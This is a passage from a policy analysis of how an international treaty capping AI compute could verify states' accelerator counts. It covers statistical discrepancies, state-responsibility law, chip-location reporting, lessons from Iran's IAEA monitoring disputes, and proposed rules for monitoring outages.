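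A gap of 800 can also be stronger evidence of missing chips if it appears at every site. If State A is 800 short at all ten, the total gap is 8,000. If the ten errors are independent, the standard error of the total is 500 times the square root of ten, or about 1,580, so the gap is five standard errors and almost certainly not chance. But if every site uses the same mistaken power allowance, the errors add up, the standard error of the total is 5,000, and the gap is still only 1.6 standard errors. To tell which case applies, inspectors can count the accelerators at one site by hand and use the result to correct the allowance. If the other nine gaps then disappear, the allowance was wrong, and if they remain, chips are missing.

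### An excess at the same site

If the feed gives 53,800 accelerators instead of 46,200, the difference from the declaration is again 3,800, but repairs and shipping can't explain it. A chip on a repair bench or in a truck draws no power at the site, so it can only lower the reading. If 2,100 chips are under repair and 900 are in transit, the site should have 47,000 running. The feed is therefore 6,800 above the expected count, or 13.6 standard errors, and every additional chip that State A reports as broken increases the difference.

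An excess is also more serious because it casts doubt on the signed declaration. With a shortfall, the declaration may still be correct, since all 50,000 accelerators could exist while some are not sending data. But if the excess consists of accelerators, State A has more than it declared, and its official signed an incomplete list.

Some innocent explanations remain, and the inspectorate can test them. A monthly delivery that State A hasn't yet declared would account for 3,000 accelerators but leave 3,800, or 7.6 standard errors, unexplained. The site may have connected other machines to the same meter, or replaced older chips with models that use more electricity. Newer chips would explain the whole excess only if power use per accelerator were 1.6 kilowatts, 14% above the allowance. If the site's chips can identify themselves by remote attestation, the inspectorate can compare the number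 that respond with the power estimate. If 47,000 chips respond but power use is far too high for that number, the site has either other equipment or accelerators that nobody enrolled, and a visit can determine which.

A careful cheat would probably keep undeclared chips in a building without a meter, so an excess at a declared site is more likely to come from late paperwork than from deception. Diverting chips from a declared site would produce a shortfall, so the shortfall of 800 should not be dismissed entirely. Still, the inspectorate should ask about an excess sooner than about a shortfall, because undeclared chips can be moved out of a building overnight. It could set a deadline of perhaps three days and send inspectors promptly if the answer is unsatisfactory.

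### When the evidence stays ambiguous

Baker and colleagues set out five increasingly severe responses to evidence that is inconclusive about a state's compliance:

- **Requests for clarification.** They cite a 1985 study that recommended a standing commission of experts from all parties, which would deal promptly with ambiguities and misunderstandings.
- **A focused investigation.** Inspectors apply their usual methods more intensively to the doubtful site or organisation, for example by sampling more chips or interviewing more staff.
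- **More intrusive verification.** More people examine the state's declarations, starting with its own employees. In the end, inspectors might read computer code that would normally stay confidential.
- **A precautionary pause.** In extreme cases, the verifier demands that the state switch off some or all of its AI computing while the investigation continues.
- **Partial penalties or threats.** The enforcing parties apply part of a penalty, or apply it with some probability.

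A focused investigation is enough for the 800 accelerators, because a hand count would answer the question. Reading State A's code would show what its chips were doing, but not how many there were. A pause would be even less worthwhile. At the rental price of $2 an hour that Baker and colleagues assume for an Nvidia H100, switching off the first site would cost about $2.4 million a day, and it would not affect chips that had already left. A pause makes more sense if inspectors suspect that a forbidden training run is under way at a declared site.

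Partial penalties are meant to deter a state from committing many small, ambiguous violations that add up to a large one. The IAEA worries about the same strategy with nuclear material, and calls it protracted diversion. But a penalty for each unexplained gap of 800 would punish honest states for measurement errors several times a year. Adding up the gaps across sites and months, and acting only when the total is too large to be measurement error, would deter the same strategy while punishing honest states less often.

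State A could also try to keep the evidence ambiguous by refusing to cooperate. Baker and colleagues note that the parties could define a refusal as a procedural violation and presume that it hides something more serious, as in nuclear non-proliferation. The inspectorate could then refer a refused visit upward without first proving that chips were missing.

According to VCDNP (2022), a Vienna research centre, the IAEA must report nuclear non-compliance to the UN General Assembly as well as the Security Council. The inspectorate in a compute treaty would more likely report to a council of the parties. Its report should include both original records, the correspondence, the inspectors' count and the number of accelerators still unexplained, so that governments can judge the dispute themselves.

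The response should also depend on what the inspectors found. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) gives the example of small-scale chip smuggling, which would warrant a weaker response than an unauthorised training run. The Council of the European Union's fisheries rules set penalties by formula. A country that overfishes a quota by up to 10% normally loses the same amount from a later quota. The deduction rises to 1.2 times the excess for overfishing of 10 to 20%, and to twice the excess above 50%. If State A held 1,120,000 accelerators under a cap of one million, the same scale would cut its next cap by 144,000. This formula works only when the excess can be measured, so the parties would still have to decide case by case how to respond to a broken seal or a refused visit.

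## Who is responsible for a disagreement or a missing feed

Suppose the readings from State A's first site stop. A technician may have unplugged the wrong cable, or the chip maker may have sent out faulty firmware. The company that runs the feed may have lost a server, or a ministry may have ordered the site to disconnect. The inspectorate receives nothing in any of these cases. Unless the treaty assigns responsibilities in advance, each party can blame another.

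### What each party controls

It makes sense to hold a party responsible only for what it controls.

| Party | What it controls | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Data-center operator | The building, its power and network, repair and delivery records | Accurate site counts, working connections, prompt notice of faults |
| Chip maker | Private keys, firmware, sales records | Secure keys, firmware faults, a full list of chips sold |
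| Feed operator | Servers and the software that processes readings | Lost, late or altered readings |
| Inspectorate | Comparisons, calibration, its own instruments | False alarms, slow inspections, leaks |
| Host state | Law, customs, access to its territory, its own military sites | The signed declaration, access for inspectors, enforcement against operators |

To find out who lost a reading, the inspectorate needs a record of each handover. The instrument at the site would number its readings, and the feed operator would return a signed receipt for each one. If reading 1,204 never reaches the inspectorate but the site has a receipt for it, the feed operator lost it. If the site has no receipt, the reading probably never left the site. A feed operator could withhold a receipt to shift the blame to the site, so the instrument should also keep a sealed copy of every reading for inspectors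 to collect.

Faulty firmware is easier to identify because it should affect every site that installed it, including those in other countries. If State A blames an update but nobody else's chips have stopped responding, the explanation is weak.

### When a company's mistake becomes the state's

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) sets out the general rules. The articles aren't a treaty, but lawyers generally regard them as customary law, which binds states without a treaty. A state is responsible for conduct that breaches one of its obligations and is attributable to it, meaning the law treats the conduct as the state's own.

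The conduct of a state's organs, such as its ministries, army and customs service, is always attributable to the state, even when officials disobey their instructions. If an army unit hides 3,000 accelerators from the ministry that compiles State A's declaration, the concealment is attributable to State A.

Private conduct is attributable to a state that directs or controls it. State A would be responsible if its ministry told a company to disconnect the feed, but licensing or subsidising the company would not normally be enough. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that financing, training and equipping the Contra rebels in Nicaragua did not make the United States responsible for their abuses.

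A state can also adopt private conduct as its own. When militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, the Court did not attribute the initial attack to Iran, but it did attribute the continuing occupation to Iran, because Iran's leaders had approved it and decided to maintain it. If a company in State A disconnected its site in protest and the technology minister announced that the site would stay disconnected, State A would probably have adopted the company's decision.

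Otherwise, a private operator's error is not the state's. This is an important legal difference between a feed and a signed declaration. Suppose a technician at the first site enters 50,000 accelerators instead of 53,000. If the figure goes straight to the inspectorate, State A has arguably done nothing wrong. If it goes to a ministry and a minister signs a declaration containing it, the incorrect declaration is State A's own act, whoever made the original mistake.

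A treaty can close this gap, because a treaty's own "tailor-made" rules generally prevail over the general law, according to the textbook chapter *State Responsibility*. The drafter has two main options:

- "State A shall ensure that readings from every declared site reach the inspectorate each day." State A is in breach when the readings stop, even if a company caused the fault, unless it has a recognised excuse.
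- "State A shall take all reasonable measures to ensure that the readings reach the inspectorate." State A is in breach only if it did too little to prevent or correct the fault. Lawyers call this a duty of due diligence.

States can have a duty of due diligence even without such a clause. In 1946, mines in Albanian waters damaged two British destroyers. The Court did not find that Albania had laid the mines, but held it responsible because it must have known about them and gave no warning. For compute, diligence would probably include legally requiring operators to report, having the power to inspect and fine them, and investigating when the inspectorate warns of a problem. If State A had received four warnings about the same site and sent nobody to look, it would struggle to show diligence.

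The diligence standard can reward poor administration. South Korea and Egypt, whose nuclear regulators were weak, escaped a non-compliance finding. Such leniency gives a state less reason to improve its regulator. A compute treaty should therefore use the strict wording for the signed declaration, inspectors' access and the feeds from large sites. Diligence is a fairer standard for small private holdings, which a government may not know about.

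State A cannot reasonably answer for the firmware of a foreign chip maker either, and the maker's home state would not automatically be responsible. Each party that has chip makers on its territory should therefore promise to make them disclose faults and supply sales lists.

### Which figure counts while a dispute is open

An investigation may take weeks, and in the meantime the inspectorate needs a figure to compare with the cap. Suppose State A has added accelerators and now declares 980,000, under a cap of one million. The table shows which figure would count under three default rules if the feed implied 50,000 more accelerators than declared, and if it implied 50,000 fewer.

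| Default rule | Feed implies 1,030,000 | Feed implies 930,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The declaration stands | 980,000 | 980,000 |
| The feed stands unless State A rebuts it | 1,030,000 | 930,000 |
| The figure less favourable to State A stands | 1,030,000 | 980,000 |

If the declaration stands during a dispute, State A has an incentive to declare too few accelerators and then prolong the dispute. It could hold 1,030,000 while the inspectorate counted 980,000, and could add another 20,000 without appearing to break the cap. This rule would suit State A's negotiators, but the other parties would bear all the risk of delay.

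If the feed's count stands by default, State A, which holds the site records, has to disprove any excess. But State A could disconnect 50,000 working accelerators from the feed and gain room under the cap for 50,000 more. The rule also gives whoever controls the feed, or their home government, a reason to inflate the readings. State A would then have to prove that the extra accelerators did not exist, perhaps by opening every site.

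If the less favourable figure stands, State A gains only by both under-declaring and lowering the feed. It therefore has good reason to help settle the dispute quickly, but rivals would have a reason to inflate the feed and then stall the inspection. The treaty could limit this by giving the inspectorate 30 days to count once State A opens its sites, after which the declaration would stand. Each reading should also need support from a second instrument before it counts against State A.

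The less favourable figure is probably the best default, but the treaty has to define "less favourable" for each limit. Under a cap, it is the higher count. If the treaty instead froze each state at its opening inventory, it would be the lower opening count, because a higher one would give State A more room to grow.

The rule should also ignore gaps within measurement error. If the power allowance is 1% too low at every site, the feed will count roughly 9,800 too many accelerators in a state that has 980,000. An honest state just below its cap should not have to switch off chips because of this error.

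A provisional figure does not establish that the declaration was false. In nuclear safeguards, the IAEA's Board must give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. Carlson explains that negotiators added this requirement partly to protect states against trivial complaints. But the Board may act without proof of diversion if the IAEA cannot verify that none has taken place. A compute treaty should give states the same opportunity to respond and also allow action without proof of a violation, because otherwise a state could avoid action by destroying the evidence.

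### Who reports a misplaced chip

A chip may pass from its designer to a server maker, a distributor, a cloud company and a second-hand buyer. If each owner has to report the chip's location, responsibility can be lost at any resale. CSET therefore recommends that US regulators make a single entity responsible, however often a chip changes hands, for knowing where it should be, verifying its location and reporting when it is elsewhere. That entity could be the Bureau of Industry and Security itself, the chip designers or trusted third parties.

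CSET also recommends that a third party certified by the Bureau run the landmark and reporting servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. A chip company, for example, may lose a customer by reporting honestly. CSET would let responsible entities choose their own methods at first, and the Bureau could require particular ones after a testing period.

The proposed Chip Security Act relies more on companies. Exporters would have primary responsibility, though the Commerce Department could require additional checks, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), an opinion article in favour of the bill. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund stresses that the location data would stay with the companies unless there was a problem to report,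 and that agencies would get no real-time feed.

This may reassure customers who worry about surveillance, but it would not work for a treaty. The inspectorate would see only the evidence that a company considered credible, and that company might be a national champion of State A or of a rival. The inspectorate should hold the list of expected locations, and a certified operator should run the servers and be required to report a misplaced chip within a day or so. All the parties would have to approve the operator, since Beijing would be unlikely to accept one certified by Washington alone.

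The single entity would be responsible for detecting and reporting a misplaced chip, but State A would still have to explain how the chip left its site. If the same company reported chips missing and investigated why, it could hide its own errors.

### A feed run by a company from a rival state

In 2025, China's cyber regulator questioned Nvidia about backdoors, citing American AI experts who it said had "revealed" that Nvidia's chips could track location and be shut down remotely (Schneier 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). This is weak evidence of how a government might react to a mandatory feed run by an American company.

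The other parties would have the opposite worry about a feed run by a company from State A, because the government could order the company to hide a shortfall. If anyone proved such an order, the false readings would be State A's own conduct, because it directed them. The same would apply to a rival government that ordered its chip maker to inflate State A's count. But these orders would be secret, so the treaty should make them harder to carry out instead of relying on liability afterwards.

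The test-ban treaty's shared data centre is a partial model. For compute, each instrument could send the same signed reading simultaneously to State A and to an international data centre. A company carrying the data could delay a reading, but could not alter it without invalidating the signature. If State A's site locations were secret, the centre could share the totals with other parties but withhold the individual readings.

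The instruments are harder to trust. State A may fear that they contain hidden transmitters, while the inspectorate may fear that State A has altered them. Mayhew and colleagues report that similar questions about authenticating equipment were still unresolved when the Trilateral Initiative ended in 2002. In that initiative, the United States, Russia and the IAEA tried to place surplus weapons material under international verification.

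Random selection is one partial solution. The inspectorate delivers 20 identical meters, State A picks ten at random to take apart, and the inspectorate seals and installs the others. If two of the 20 contained transmitters, State A would have a 76% chance of finding at least one. Inspectors could later remove a few installed meters to check for tampering.

Chip keys are harder to handle this way because their manufacturer creates them and could in principle keep copies, which would let it fabricate replies from chips that don't exist. The parties should therefore not count replies from a rival company's chips against State A unless a power meter or a physical count supports them.

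### Iran's withheld recordings, 2021 to 2022

Iran's dispute with the IAEA is an example of a state withholding monitoring data in stages. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted more monitoring than ordinary safeguards require. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018. On February 15, 2021, Iran gave the IAEA eight days' notice that it would stop what it called voluntary transparency measures, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021). One of these was giving the IAEA early design information on new plants. The IAEA replied that this was a legal obligation and that Iran's safeguards agreement had no mechanism for suspending it.

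On February 21 the two sides agreed on a compromise for up to three months, in which the cameras and other instruments would keep running but the data would stay in Iran. Iran's atomic energy organisation said it would record and keep the data for that period, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (2021). In May the two sides extended the arrangement to June 24. The day after it ran out, the IAEA (2021) told the Security Council that Iran had not indicated whether it would continue. In practice Iran kept letting inspectors service the equipment every three months and stored the data under seal.

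The aim was to preserve continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that lets inspectors rely on an earlier count without starting again. If Iran resumed its commitments, inspectors were to open the recordings and compare them with its declarations. But the record already had a gap, because an incident in June 2021 had damaged some of the equipment and destroyed data at a workshop in Karaj that made centrifuge components. Iran didn't allow replacement cameras until December, and the IAEA couldn't be certain that the workshop had produced nothing in the meantime.

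In June 2022 Iran demanded that the IAEA remove the extra monitoring equipment, and inspectors took down 27 cameras, an enrichment monitor and a flow meter. The removal began a day after the IAEA's Board censured Iran over nuclear material at three undeclared sites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran is removing 27 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, U.N. says* (2022). The timing suggests that Iran used the monitoring as leverage in the separate dispute over those sites.

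In the June 2022 edition of *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, the IAEA said that it might still be able to check Iran's declarations if the interruption in monitoring lasted no more than three to four weeks. By September, it had lasted more than 12 weeks. In its September 2022 report, the IAEA said that Iran would now have to provide all its records, and that the agency would have to check them, apply additional safeguards and test whether the stored recordings were complete and accurate. Even then, it expected "considerable challenges" in confirming how many centrifuges Iran had.

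Inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants, and in August 2022 they were counting the rows of centrifuges in operation. But they couldn't verify how many centrifuges workshops had made while the cameras were off. A similar problem would arise with accelerators. If the feed from State A's first site stopped for 60 days, inspectors could afterwards count the 50,000 chips and check their serial numbers. They couldn't determine what the chips had computed during those 60 days, which could be about a quarter of the forbidden training run of 10^27 operations.

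### Iran after the attacks

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance over undeclared material and activities. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States followed on June 22. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. In July, Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. In September, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for restarting inspections, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November, on the day the Board adopted a new resolution on Iran.

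The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, dated June 4, 2026, reports that the agency could no longer say how large Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium was or where it was kept. The IAEA estimated that just before the attacks Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60%, close to weapons grade. In the months before the report, inspectors had visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

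Iran argued in February 2026 that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The United States and Israel attacked again later that month. In November, Iran said that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat, but reaffirmed its commitment to resume its safeguards obligations when conditions allowed (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*). The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that no technical reason prevented access, and that the IAEA had lacked continuity of knowledge for a year and a half (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

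Iran's argument has some merit. Bombing can destroy instruments and make a site dangerous, and the IAEA itself chose to withdraw in 2025. The law of state responsibility excuses a state when an irresistible force or unforeseen event makes it materially impossible to meet an obligation. But "impracticable" is a lower standard than "impossible", and the excuse lasts only as long as the impossibility.

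The excuse also does not apply to every site. The 2025 attacks left 13 of Iran's 22 declared facilities unaffected. Three of these are the units at Bushehr, and in the months before the June 2026 report, the IAEA received no information about the other ten and had no access to them. According to Carlson, the standard safeguards agreement already covers temporary obstacles such as a major safety problem. The state and the IAEA must promptly arrange another way for inspectors to do their work, and a state that makes no good-faith effort to do so is refusing cooperation. As of 2022, nobody had invoked that provision.

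A state must still report when its instruments have been destroyed. In November 2025 the IAEA reminded Iran that it had to report on the affected facilities and their material "without delay". A written account would not have proved where the uranium was, but it would have given inspectors claims to check.

### Rules for an outage

These rules assume that State A has ten sites and that training runs above 10^27 operations are banned. They would apply to each site separately, so damage at one could not excuse missing feeds from the other nine.

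1. **Notice.** The site operator reports an unexpected outage to the ministry and the inspectorate within 24 hours, with the suspected cause. It announces planned maintenance two weeks ahead. The inspectorate raises its questions in confidence at first. Mayhew and colleagues draw this lesson from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which collapsed in 2019 after public accusations had hardened both sides' positions.
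2. **Stored readings.** Instruments keep recording under the inspectorate's seal when the connection fails. State A must hand over the recordings within seven days of the outage's end, whatever other disputes are under way. Iran's sealed recordings were of little use because the IAEA never had a right to collect them by a fixed date.
3. **Repair deadline.** The deadline depends on how many accelerators have stopped reporting. The forbidden run takes about 11.6 million chip-days, meaning one chip working for one day. If the treaty tolerates a tenth of that in unmonitored time, one site may be offline for 23 days, five sites for less than five days, and all ten for a little over two. The allowance covers any 12 months, because a state could pause a training run and resume it during the next outage. Time for which State A supplies complete stored readings doesn't count.
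4. **Substitute figures.** Until the allowance runs out, the inspectorate uses the last signed count plus any deliveries since then. After that it counts the site at full capacity, on the model of the power-plant rule for missing data. In compute accounting, it treats all the unmonitored chip-hours as unexplained from the first day. Ten days at a site with 50,000 accelerators adds 12 million chip-hours.
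5. **Signed fallback.** Within five days of losing the feed, State A signs a count for the site, explains how staff made it, and renews it every month. If an attack or fire has destroyed the site, the declaration lists what survived and where it went. Suspending the feed never suspends this duty.
6. **Inspection.** Inspectors may visit at any time during an outage and must be allowed in once the allowance runs out. If the site is unsafe, State A and the inspectorate have a week to agree on an alternative, such as moving the surviving chips to another building for counting.

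The allowance in the third rule is demanding. It would require each of the ten sites to report 99.4% of the time if spread evenly among them. American power plants do about as well with their emissions monitors, but they have had decades of practice. A trial period could start with a larger allowance.

Some data centers have no outside network connection and can't send a continuous feed. For these sites, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* describes periodic on-site audits as an alternative under the bill. A treaty could likewise rely on the signed count, sealed recordings and scheduled visits, without treating the site as permanently in breach.

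Fault should affect the penalties but not the checks. If receipts show that the feed operator lost the data, State A's site should not be counted at full capacity. State A should still sign a count and admit inspectors, because its accelerators were unmonitored whoever caused the outage. The feed operator would pay for the extra visit and could lose its certification if it failed repeatedly.

The inspectorate also has to protect the data it collects. Liechtenstein reports that Iran complained in 2026 about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and demanded that the IAEA keep Iran's information confidential. If the inspectorate leaked State A's readings, State A should be able to demand an investigation and new security measures, and to switch temporarily to signed counts and visits for the exposed sites.

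None of these rules can force a government to reconnect its sites. If State A disconnected all ten sites, stopped signing counts and turned inspectors away, the treaty should treat that as a material breach in itself, as Carlson does when a state prevents a safeguards agreement from working. The treaty should also specify what the other parties may withhold in response, such as shipments of new accelerators.
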